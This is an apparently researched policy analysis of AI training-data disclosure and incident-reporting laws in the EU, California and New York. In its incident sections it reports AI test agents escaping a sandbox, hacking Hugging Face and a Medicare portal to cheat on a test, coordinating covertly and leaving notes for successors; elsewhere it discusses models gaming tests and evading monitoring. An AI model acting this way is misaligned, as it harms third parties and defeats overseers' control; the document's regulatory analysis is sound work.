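In the first of the EU summary's three parts, the developer identifies itself and the model, gives the date it last collected data, describes the languages, and ticks a size range for each type of data. The ranges are wide. For text, the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes), a 10,000-fold difference.

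The second part covers sources, and the amount of detail depends on the kind of source:

- Public datasets. The developer names each large one and describes the others in general terms. "Large" means more than 3% of all the public datasets that it used for that type of data.
- Private datasets. If the developer licensed data from copyright holders, it only has to say so and give the type of data. It names other private datasets only if they are already publicly known.
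- Material it collected from the web. The developer names its crawlers, describes how they behaved and what they collected, and lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- User data. The developer says whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other products.
- Synthetic data. The developer identifies the AI models that generated it.
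- Anything else, such as books it scanned itself or data it paid people to label.

In the third part, on data processing, the developer describes how it honored copyright holders' opt-outs from data mining and gives a "general description" of how it avoided or removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content.

This last item is the closest the template comes to covering safety filtering, but it applies only to illegal content. A published paper on pathogens is usually legal, so the developer in the example could leave its filter out of the summary. A company could still describe such a filter in the template's optional box for other information about processing.

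The thresholds also let developers leave out small datasets that matter for safety. If a developer uses 10 trillion tokens of public text, it doesn't have to name a dataset of up to 300 billion tokens. A safety test with 1,000 questions of 200 tokens each has only 200,000 tokens, so the developer could train on it without having to name it. The domain list has the same weakness, because naming a large code-sharing site shows that the developer collected something from it, but not whether that included test questions posted there.

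The latest collection date can help a regulator check whether a model was trained on the questions used to test it. If the date is March 2026 and researchers wrote a test in May, the developer cannot have collected the questions by the stated date. A regulator could therefore require newly written tests and use the summary to confirm that they were written after the latest collection date. This fails if the developer got the questions early or kept training the model on fresh data, though the template requires it to disclose continuous training.

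The European Commission also recommends something like a membership query. It suggests that developers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they took protected content from a domain that is not on the published list. But this is voluntary, it applies to websites rather than single documents, and its main users would be copyright holders. The AI Office will not check whether specific content was in the data when it supervises the summary, because the Act rules out a "work-by-work assessment".

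### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 requires developers to post documentation on their websites before they release a generative AI system to Californians or substantially modify one. It reaches back to systems released since 2022. The California Civil Code's *Civil Code section 3111* lists twelve items that the summary of the datasets must include:

1. their sources or owners
2. how they serve the system's purpose
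3. how many data points they contain, which can be a general range
4. what types of data points they contain
5. whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and why
10. when the data was collected
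11. when the developer first used them
12. whether it used synthetic data

Systems that only serve security, fly aircraft or work for federal defence are exempt.

| Safety question | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the data contain test questions? | No direct answer; the latest collection date can rule out newer tests | No direct answer; the collection period can do the same |
| Did the developer remove hazardous but legal material? | Optional | Whether it cleaned the data, and for what purpose |
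| Did it remove child abuse or terrorist material? | General description of the measures | Whether it cleaned the data, and for what purpose |
| Did the data contain personal information? | Whether it used user data; general descriptions of some datasets | Yes or no |

California's law is slightly better than the EU's on hazardous material because the ninth item covers data cleaning for any purpose. The developer in the example would have to mention that it removed documents on pathogens, but it could do so in a few words. Lobbying weakened the bill in the legislature, where amendments replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and let developers give ranges instead of exact numbers. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law never defines "high-level".

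Neither law requires a developer to report how much a filter removed, how much it missed, or whether the developer searched its data for safety tests. The last gap matters because none of the 13 companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index disclosed the overlap between training data and test questions.

### Who has published what

The EU disclosure duty began for new models nine days after the template came out, while older models have until August 2027. The largest developers published nothing that followed the template for most of the year before enforcement began in August 2026.

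For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for summaries in January 2026, giving both 12 and 20 January as the search date. They used search engines and AI search tools, and checked model pages, legal pages and technical reports by hand. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found no summaries. They then used an index of open-source models to find four summaries from smaller developers, along with a Microsoft document for Phi-4 that resembled the template but did not claim to be the legal summary.

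At least two of the large developers released models after the duty began. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Google launched Gemini 3 in November, each with a very brief description of the training data in its model card. The companies could cite the template's late publication as a reason for not complying, and both told reporters they were still working out the requirements. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, reply that if small open-source teams could meet the requirements, well-funded companies could too.

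The reviewers scored the five documents on 242 points, such as whether the developer had named a contact and whether its answers were clear. Apertus, a Swiss public project, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document got 33% and 25%. In response to the template's question about public datasets, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

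These scores measure how well a developer filled in the form. One reviewer scored each document and another checked the scores, but neither inspected the training data, so a document that was complete and well written but deliberately false could have earned an A. Bria AI, which says it trains only on licensed data, did well partly because the template requires so little information about licensed data.

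Companies published more summaries as enforcement approached. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) 29 July and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) 30 July, a few days before the Commission's powers took effect. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where two of the reviewers work, gives the count at about that time. The group's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in late August the Commission sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had still not published a summary.

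The timing fits the view that companies comply once someone can fine them, although some may have needed the year to prepare. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the company began rolling out the model, which suggests that it now treats the summary as part of a release. Coverage was still uneven in the summer, when AI Accountability Lab found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose cheating produced METR's three different scores.

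The new summaries say little about safety. The lab reports that xAI's summary for its Grok model does not mention child abuse material, or any relevant measures, in the section on removing illegal content. A reader can't tell from this whether xAI had no filter or failed to describe one. But the AI Office now has an obvious question to ask, which it would not have had without the template.

As with safety frameworks, version control is a problem. According to its page on *GPT-5.5* (2026), the lab evaluated OpenAI's summary on 9 July, and OpenAI had last updated that summary on 26 June. OpenAI's current copy is labelled version 1 and dated 29 July. If the lab's dates are right, OpenAI changed or replaced the text, but the version number doesn't show this. The lab may be mistaken, however, since its page also gives GPT-5's release date for GPT-5.5.

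Companies complied faster with California's law, AB 2013, but gave less detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had posted their documents by January 2026, when Shen and colleagues finished their paper, while xAI sued to block the law. OpenAI's short document refers to "publicly available data", data from partners and data from users. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI, from advertising to YouTube. Anthropic's document was the most detailed and tried to cover every item on the law's list. Shen and colleagues judged that none of the three was specific enough to protect anyone's personal data or copyright.

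### The nutrition-label comparison

Supporters of data transparency often compare it to nutrition labels on food. Shen and colleagues accept the comparison but use it to show that disclosures can be inaccurate and weakly enforced. American nutrition labels became widespread after 1973, and in 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of randomly sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Competitors sometimes sue each other over false claims, but consumers have no right to sue under federal law.

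Shen and colleagues call this an *enforcement gap*, the distance between what a law requires and what anyone makes companies do. The gap is wide for AB 2013, which names no enforcer and sets no common format. A private party that sued under California's unfair competition law would have to show that it lost money because the developer failed to *disclose* something, which is harder than showing harm from the use of its data. The EU has a much narrower gap, with a standard form, a named regulator and large fines.

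Training-data summaries are harder to check than food labels, because an inspector can measure the vitamins in a box of cereal but nobody can measure a model's training data from the model. However, the AI Office has perhaps a hundred summaries to read, while food agencies face hundreds of thousands of claims. The Office could examine the records behind every summary that matters for safety if it hired people who understood those records.

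There is also a *specification gap* between the purpose of a disclosure and what developers have to disclose. Someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on her medical history can't find out from a statement that the data includes personal information. She needs a membership query, which no current law requires developers to offer. The gap is wider for hazardous material. Shen and colleagues map more than a dozen purposes to the disclosures they need, but removing dangerous knowledge isn't one of those purposes, and neither law requires developers to report how well they filtered it out.

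The *impact gap* arises when accurate information doesn't lead to better conduct. Readers may not understand the information, or may have no alternative product to switch to if every developer trains on most of the internet. Companies may also respond in ways that defeat the purpose of disclosure. After American law required labels to list sesame as an allergen, more foods listed it, because wrongly declaring sesame is less risky for a company than failing to declare it. Google's statement that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material protects the company in a similar way, because it is true whatever the datasets contain.

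The drinking-water reports in Massachusetts improved suppliers' conduct, but they listed for households the legal limits their supplier had broken. A training-data summary includes no limit to compare the data with, so the public has less reason to be angry.

### A false statement to punish

The best reply to Shen and colleagues is that even a weak summary puts a company on record. Without one, a developer that never filtered its data has made no false statement. If it has written that it removes child abuse material with automated filters, a regulator only needs to find that no filter ran, not that the model caused harm or that filtering was necessary. The European Commission requires the summary to be accurate and given in good faith, and can fine a company if it isn't.

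A statement in a training-data disclosure helps enforcement only if it is specific enough to be proven false. "We take steps to reduce illegal content" is true of almost any developer. An inspector can check "In March 2026 we ran a classifier over all web text and removed 41,200 documents" against the developer's logs. The EU template accepts a general description and AB 2013 accepts a high-level one, so a cautious company can choose vague statements like the first.

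Lawyers have good reason to choose vague disclosure. Shen and colleagues point out that a candid account of training data can expose a developer to copyright and privacy claims that would cost far more than a penalty for saying too little. Because the same document covers copyright and safety, fear of copyright suits can keep the safety information vague too. A regulator could avoid some of this by separately collecting facts about filtering that don't reveal whose books the developer used: what the filter was meant to catch, how many documents it removed, and how many it missed in a test on known examples.

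## Reporting incidents and models used inside the company

Model reports and training-data summaries describe a model at release, so they can't cover what happens afterwards, when millions of people use it and some find ways around its safeguards. They also leave out models that a company uses only internally. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a model report when it makes a model available to a third party, except for outside testing. A company could therefore use its most capable model for a year to write code and train other models without publishing a report on it.

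California and New York address these gaps with incident reports and regular summaries about the internal use of models. But California said the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

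1. Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

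New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. Small changes in the facts can decide whether a company has to report.

| Event | Must the developer report it? | Words that decide |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | "results in death or bodily injury" |
| A thief uses the copied weights to injure one person | Probably | The same words, which set no minimum number of victims |
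| A model acting without supervision carries out a cyberattack that does $200 million of damage | Probably not | "more than one billion dollars" |
| A developer loses control of a model, which breaks into another company's network | Not as a loss of control | "causing death or bodily injury" |
| A model tricks its developer into switching off monitoring during ordinary work | Only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | "in a manner that demonstrates" |
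| A model does the same in a test built to provoke it | No | "outside of the context of an evaluation" |

The injury conditions exclude many of the events regulators would most want to know about. If a criminal group stole a frontier model and removed its safeguards, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell California until somebody was hurt. This fits badly with the law's stated purpose. The legislature wrote in the statute's opening findings, which AGORA reproduces, that timely reports let the government respond when dangerous capabilities *emerge*.

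The bill was broader at first. A press release from California State Senator Wiener gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would report. The explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* traces the condition of death or bodily injury to late amendments. When Newsom signed the bill, the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) still described it as covering cyberattacks and unsafe behaviour by autonomous systems, so many readers probably expected the law to cover an event like the one at Hugging Face.

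The first version of New York's law would almost certainly have covered it. That version required a report on any event suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Its examples included a model acting on its own without a user's request, unauthorised access to the model's weights, and a critical failure of technical controls. The state repealed this definition and adopted California's before the law took effect.

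The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The definition has no billion-dollar minimum for damage. The Code of Practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. A developer can still dispute what counts as "serious", but an incident can be reportable even if nobody has been injured.

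### Deadlines and when they start

| | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that it occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | becomes aware that its model was involved |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
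| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that EU deadlines for reporting incidents range from 2 to 15 days. The shortest is for disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The breach deadline is presumably shorter because authorities can still limit the damage if they hear of it quickly.

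Companies have less room to delay the start of the reporting period in New York than in California. Suppose engineers find on Monday that a model has probably deceived its monitoring system, and the company's lawyers confirm two weeks later that the event meets the legal definition. In California, the company could argue that it discovered a *critical safety incident* only when the lawyers finished. In New York, the deadline would probably be Thursday, because the engineers' findings already supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. National Law Review (2026) advises companies to record when they learned each relevant fact, and the state would need that same record to prove a report was late.

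Incident report forms in California and New York are required to ask only for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to explain the cause, list the safeguards that failed, or identify whose systems the model entered. It may amend the report when it learns more, but neither New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) nor the California law requires it to. A company could report accurately on the second day of an investigation, learn on the tenth that the damage was far worse, and have no duty to update the report.

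### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test ran without the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity by the models, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face to find information that would let them cheat on the test. METR later counted about 1,200 agents, which communicated on a covert message board, and some of them took part in the hack, according to KALW's *Lawmakers demand more safeguards on OpenAI, following cyber attack* (2026).

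In this timeline, the dates of the attack and of OpenAI's discovery of it come from the company's own technical report. The timeline also includes a second case, in which OpenAI's agents gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | OpenAI's agents gain access to the Medicare portal |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
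| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly |
| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI |
| August | OpenAI knows of the Medicare access |
| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its investigation |
| 10 September | OpenAI tells the Australian government about the Medicare access |
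| Late September | OpenAI discloses that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with US government websites |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues described this sequence in a letter to OpenAI that relied on public reporting. OpenAI told the public one day after it learned of its agents' role. If the legal duties had applied, the deadlines would have been 23 July in New York, 25 July under the EU Code and 4 August in California. A report on 21 July would have met all of them.

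The longer delay was the week between the end of the attack and OpenAI's discovery of its own role. No reporting deadline could have shortened it, because every deadline is counted from when the developer learns of the incident. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) reports that OpenAI had formal incident response plans with escalation thresholds and staff on call, but such plans take effect only after someone notices a problem. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, after the hack, the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The deadlines can even reward poor monitoring, because a company can't miss the deadline for an incident it never discovers.

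#### Why California's duty did not apply

The first three categories in SB 53 are fairly easy to rule out. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody is known to have died or been injured. No one has reported damage anywhere near a billion dollars. The confidential information stolen from Hugging Face did not include a frontier model's weights.

The fourth category, deception against the developer, fits the incident more closely. The agents escaped OpenAI's controls, and a covert message board is at least some evidence of deception. OpenAI could reply that breaking through a software barrier is not deception, and that Hugging Face, not OpenAI, was the target. The exception for evaluations offers OpenAI limited help because it applies only if the test was designed to elicit deception against the developer, and this test was designed to elicit hacking.

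The remaining condition is that the behaviour shows materially increased catastrophic risk. An unsupervised attack on a real company seems to be evidence that a model could do much greater damage elsewhere. But people can disagree about what "materially" means, and the developer is the first to decide whether to file a report. The state's view that the hack fell below the threshold is defensible, though a different reading of the fourth category would not be absurd.

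The attorneys general asked for much more than an incident form would contain. They told OpenAI to preserve eleven kinds of records, including those on when it learned of the intrusion, earlier intrusions by its models, staff concerns about safeguards, and notes that agents had reportedly left for future versions of themselves. They also demanded that OpenAI stop similar tests until it could show that it was able to run them safely. They warned of court sanctions if OpenAI failed to preserve the records and the dispute led to a lawsuit. A legislature that wanted incident reports to be useful in court could start from this list and require companies to keep such records for every serious loss of control, even if the initial report stayed short.

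#### The Medicare portal

The Medicare case shows a different weakness, delayed reporting. OpenAI knew about the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. If it first learned of the access in August, it took 10 to 40 days to tell the government.

| Deadline, if it had applied | Would a report on 10 September have met it? |
|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | No |
| EU Code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | No |
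| California, 15 days | Only if OpenAI learned of the access on or after 26 August |

These deadlines serve only as a comparison. New York's law was not yet in force, and California's definition would exclude the case unless someone was hurt or one of the other conditions applied. Even a report filed on time with California would not have reached the Australian government automatically. Neither state requires a developer to notify the organisation whose systems its model entered, except where an imminent danger to life makes that organisation the appropriate authority.

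An organisation affected by an incident can usually do the most of anyone with early notice, since it can change passwords and warn its users. Under the current state laws, it depends on the developer's goodwill or its own security team to find out. OpenAI says it has notified the organisations affected by its agents, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

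### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major AI lab to ask California to change SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI asked for a duty to monitor models during training and evaluation, and for stronger security to prevent models from getting around a company's internal controls.

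A duty to monitor would address delays like the week OpenAI lost in July. A company could no longer avoid the reporting deadline by failing to watch its agents, and the state could penalise it for that failure even if no one was harmed. But in the wording that Engadget quotes, OpenAI asked for monitoring for "potential serious incidents", which would not by itself require companies to report them. Unless the legislature also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a company could detect another intrusion like the one at Hugging Face and still not have to report it to the state.

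OpenAI's description of a serious incident is also narrow, because it covers only model conduct capable of both bypassing a third party's security and compromising that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face intrusion would qualify, because the agents obtained information they could use to cheat, but an agent that shut down a hospital's booking system without reading any records might not. Without the condition about confidential information, the description would cover both.

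Accounts differ on how much OpenAI changed its mind. The Next Web reports that OpenAI fought Wiener's first bill in 2024 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* describes the new position as a change of emphasis and notes that OpenAI's letter to Newsom in August 2025 never mentioned SB 53 by name. Nathan Calvin of Encode teased the company about its earlier conduct but welcomed the proposal, because policymakers are still unused to the idea that a model can be dangerous before release.

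The lawmakers who wrote the Californian, New York and Illinois laws wanted faster action than a statute could provide. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that on 4 September they asked the leading companies to negotiate a safety pact that third parties would verify. New York's regulator could also try to use its power over reporting requirements to collect reports on control failures that cause no injury, although a company might argue that the legislature had deliberately excluded such failures.

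### How many incidents a regulator can handle

The usual objection to a broad definition is that companies will report everything and the authority will miss the reports that matter. When New York's Department of Financial Services proposed changes to its cybersecurity rules, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) predicted that the department's triggers would lead to overreporting. It asked for a materiality threshold, so that companies would report only significant events. The Chamber is a business lobby with an interest in fewer duties, but overreporting is a real problem.

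The 2026 lawsuit gives a rough idea of how many reports to expect. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which NPR notes is more than the company had disclosed publicly. If a dozen developers each had 80 such events a year, the authority would receive 960 reports. If each report took an analyst two days, reviewing them all would take about nine full-time analysts, which a state can afford.

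A looser definition could produce far more reports. New York's first version referred to a model acting without a user's request. If a company ran 50 million agent sessions a day and the agent did something nobody asked for in one of every 100,000, a literal reading would require 500 reports a day. Nearly all would be about trivial events, such as an agent editing the wrong file. The first version also required a link to critical harm, which would have excluded most of these events, but a cautious legal department might report them anyway.

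The Department of Financial Services already uses a two-level system in its cybersecurity rules. As *Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard* explains, a "cybersecurity event" includes attempted breaches, but only an event that meets further criteria becomes an "incident" and triggers the 72-hour reporting deadline. AI laws could make a similar distinction. A company would report within days if its model entered an outsider's system without permission or escaped the environment meant to contain it. It would log lesser control failures, send the authority a count of them each quarter, and provide the logs on request.

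California would also have learned something from such counts before July. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that the state must ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents and decide how to triage it. A definition that starts with bodily injury leaves almost nothing to triage. When disasters are rare, a regulator learns more from events that nearly caused harm than from waiting for harm to occur.

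### Whether reporting should bring immunity

A company that reports an incident may be giving the state evidence of its own breach. In New York, the office that receives the report must consider passing it to the Attorney General. California allows its emergency office to send reports to other state agencies. Neither state's law guarantees a lower penalty to a company that reports its own breach, although economists have long recommended such reductions.

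OpenAI's experience may make other companies more cautious about disclosure. California's complaint draws partly on the company's own disclosures, some of them voluntary. A competitor's lawyer could reasonably conclude that publishing less about its agents makes a company harder to sue. But California also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and withholding details of dozens of incidents. If those accusations are true, a general immunity would have protected a company that disclosed only part of what it knew.

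If a state promised not to fine a company under its AI safety law for a breach that the company reported, it would give up at most $1 million per violation in California or $3 million in New York. That is a small loss in exchange for early warning of a dangerous failure. Granting immunity from every other state law would give up much more, because the state also couldn't seek a court order to change how the company tests its models.

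A narrower version would bar the state from using the report itself as evidence but let it prove the breach with logs and witnesses. The protection could be limited to complete, timely reports of events that nobody else had reported, and the state could still punish false statements. OpenAI would not have qualified for protection in the Hugging Face incident, because Hugging Face had gone to the FBI first, but it might have qualified for some of the 80 losses of control if it had reported them promptly.

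Immunity for reported incidents also makes over-reporting worse. If a report protects a company from fines, the company has a reason to report every minor failure in case one turns out to be a breach. A clear definition of a reportable incident is therefore even more important if a legislature offers immunity.

### What the states learn about internal use

Large developers send California quarterly summaries of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use", which they file through a portal hosted by Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. New York also requires these summaries, but its office must agree to any different schedule. New York's guidance makes them due 30 days after each quarter ends, so a summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April.

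The word "any" creates a possible loophole, since a company that has made no assessment may have nothing to summarise. The loophole is limited because the company must describe in its safety framework how it assesses the risks of internal use, and must follow that framework. But a company whose framework commits it to only one assessment a year could have little to report in the other three quarters.

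SB 53 doesn't define "internal use", so it's also unclear whether the term covers a model that a company is testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested rather than writing code for OpenAI's engineers, and one of the models behind them was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI's proposed amendment avoids the question by naming training and evaluation, and lawmakers could do the same for the quarterly summaries.

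#### Four kinds of information

Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies which facts about internal models a company should disclose, and Charnock and colleagues propose a list. They count a model as internally deployed if it performs "privileged" tasks that shape the company's research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models. The definition includes models that the public can also use, because a chatbot that helps customers write emails poses a different risk when it edits the code that trains its successor.

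| Category | Examples | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Test scores; how the model differs from public ones; share of computing spent on internal models | Shows how fast internal AI is advancing | Reveals strategy and may push competitors to speed up |
| Usage | Types of task; how long the model works without human direction | Shows how much damage a failure could do | Reveals valuable working methods and attracts bad publicity |
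| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; human approval; attempts to defeat the safeguards | Lets outside experts find weaknesses | Helps attackers, or a misaligned model, avoid the safeguards |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how staff report problems | Shows whether anyone is responsible for preventing misuse | Discourages a company from examining its own weak procedures |

Charnock and colleagues would address most of the risks by giving different audiences different amounts of detail. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details through secure channels. A company could also delay publishing the relationship between its internal and public models until competitors could no longer learn much from it. These measures protect secrets better than they prevent embarrassment because, as Charnock and colleagues accept, a regulator reading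 a confidential report can still find the company's practices inadequate. That is one reason a company might write the report vaguely.

Outsiders with access to a company's systems can find flaws that a written report might not reveal. David Rein of METR, for example, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

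If a full list is too burdensome, Charnock and colleagues would start with four disclosures: which worrying behaviours the company monitors for and how it would respond, how internal models differ from public ones in relevant abilities, what safeguards are in place, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The first and third are the most relevant to the Hugging Face case. If a regulator had read in June that OpenAI ran hacking tests without adequate monitoring, it would have had a specific reason to intervene. This assumes that OpenAI had described the gap honestly and that the test counted as internal use.

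Companies would update the information every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. A fixed deadline is easy to enforce because the regulator can see whether the report arrived. Requiring an update after a significant change informs the regulator sooner, but relies on the company to notice the change and judge it significant. With both rules, the regulator would wait at most 90 days for an update even if the company misjudged a change.

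Charnock and colleagues believe that companies have only weak incentives to mislead in these reports, partly because a written record could later expose them. That seems optimistic, because a company that understates a risk can avoid a costly delay now, while the record becomes a problem only if someone obtains evidence that contradicts it. They acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify a report on models they can't access. They do not estimate what the reports would cost, but they expect most of the expense to come at the start, when a company first lists its internal models.

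#### AI systems that build AI systems

The share of changes that humans review matters because a flawed model that writes training code or produces data for its successor could introduce a weakness that no one notices until the successor is in use. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California will have to respond to a more extreme possibility, in which AI fully automates AI research and each generation of models speeds up work on the next.

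In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a federal framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The EU Code already covers part of this, since a Model Report must describe the model's use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. But a company sends that report when it puts the model on the market, and by then it may have been using the model internally for these purposes for months.

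Companies have published some of this information voluntarily. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of later Codex versions, and Anthropic's estimate that its staff became four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview. Disclosure is therefore feasible, but each company chooses its own measure, so a regulator can't compare these statements or see a trend.

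Even a standard measure needs careful wording. Suppose a company makes 2,000 changes to its training process in one quarter, and human experts review 95% of them. In the next quarter, AI agents help it make 6,000 changes, and experts review 90%. The reported share has fallen by only five percentage points, but the number of unreviewed changes has risen from 100 to 600. A regulator would need the total as well as the percentage, and a description of what the reviewers did, because an expert who approves 200 changes a day has probably not read them closely.

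## How a false or incomplete report is found

Suppose a company tells a regulator that human experts reviewed 90% of last quarter's changes to its training process. This could mislead the regulator in three ways:

- The company made a false statement. Experts reviewed only 60% of the changes.
- The company left something out. The 90% covers one team's changes, and a second team made changes that nobody reviewed.
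- The figure is true but rests on a weak test. The experts looked at each change for ten seconds before approving it.

*Verification* means checking a report against evidence that the reporting company does not control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for confirming that a specific claim is true, and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a system. An auditor needs both to find a weak test, because logs can show that a model scored low on a hacking test but not whether the test was hard enough.

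| Method | False statement | Omission | Weak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors read the company's documents | If two records conflict | If one record mentions another that is missing | Often, if the documents describe the method |
| Outsiders test the released model | If the claim is about how that model behaves | Unreported dangerous behaviour, but not hidden test runs or internal models | If a better test gives a different result |
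| Auditors examine the model's internals and the test records | Most | Tests and training runs that left a trace | Yes |
| Evaluators work inside the company | Most | More than a visiting auditor would find, because they see daily work | Yes |
| Employees report wrongdoing | If they know what happened | Sometimes the only source | If they understand the test |

### Reading the company's documents

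An auditor can catch a false statement when the company's records disagree, for example when a test is dated March in the report and April in the log. Omissions are harder to catch because the company chooses what to hand over. The auditor has to notice a gap, such as test runs numbered 14 and 17 with nothing in between.

A reviewer can discover a weak test by reading a company's documents, even if every statement in them is true. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size, the way it framed its questions, and earlier METR research showing that people give poorly calibrated answers to similar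 surveys. None of these criticisms implies that Anthropic misreported the results.

Anthropic's report also relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had seen some of this evidence through other work but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. The review therefore found a weak test but did not determine whether the report also left out something important.

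A reviewer who sees both the full and the redacted version of a report can tell the public whether the redactions hide anything important without revealing what they hide. Anthropic gave METR (2025) both versions of a draft about the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would sabotage its work.

### Testing the released product

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of outsiders exposing false official figures by testing a product anyone could buy. The cars had passed the American laboratory test for nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove two of the models on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board and found emissions between 5 and 35 times the legal limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems. In September 2015, after regulators refused to certify the next year's diesels without an explanation, it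 admitted that software in the cars detected the laboratory test and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software.

The laboratory had measured the exhaust correctly, so an auditor who repeated the official test would have got the same clean result. The researchers got a different result because they changed the conditions. AI testers also have reason to vary their methods, since a model may detect a test even if nobody programmed it to. They can disguise tests as ordinary requests and send them from ordinary accounts. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving testers special treatment would undermine some tests, such as checking whether a company notices someone splitting a harmful task across several accounts. But a company's terms of service may forbid such testing, and researchers who do it risk losing their accounts or facing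 legal action. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose legal protection for good-faith testers who follow agreed rules.

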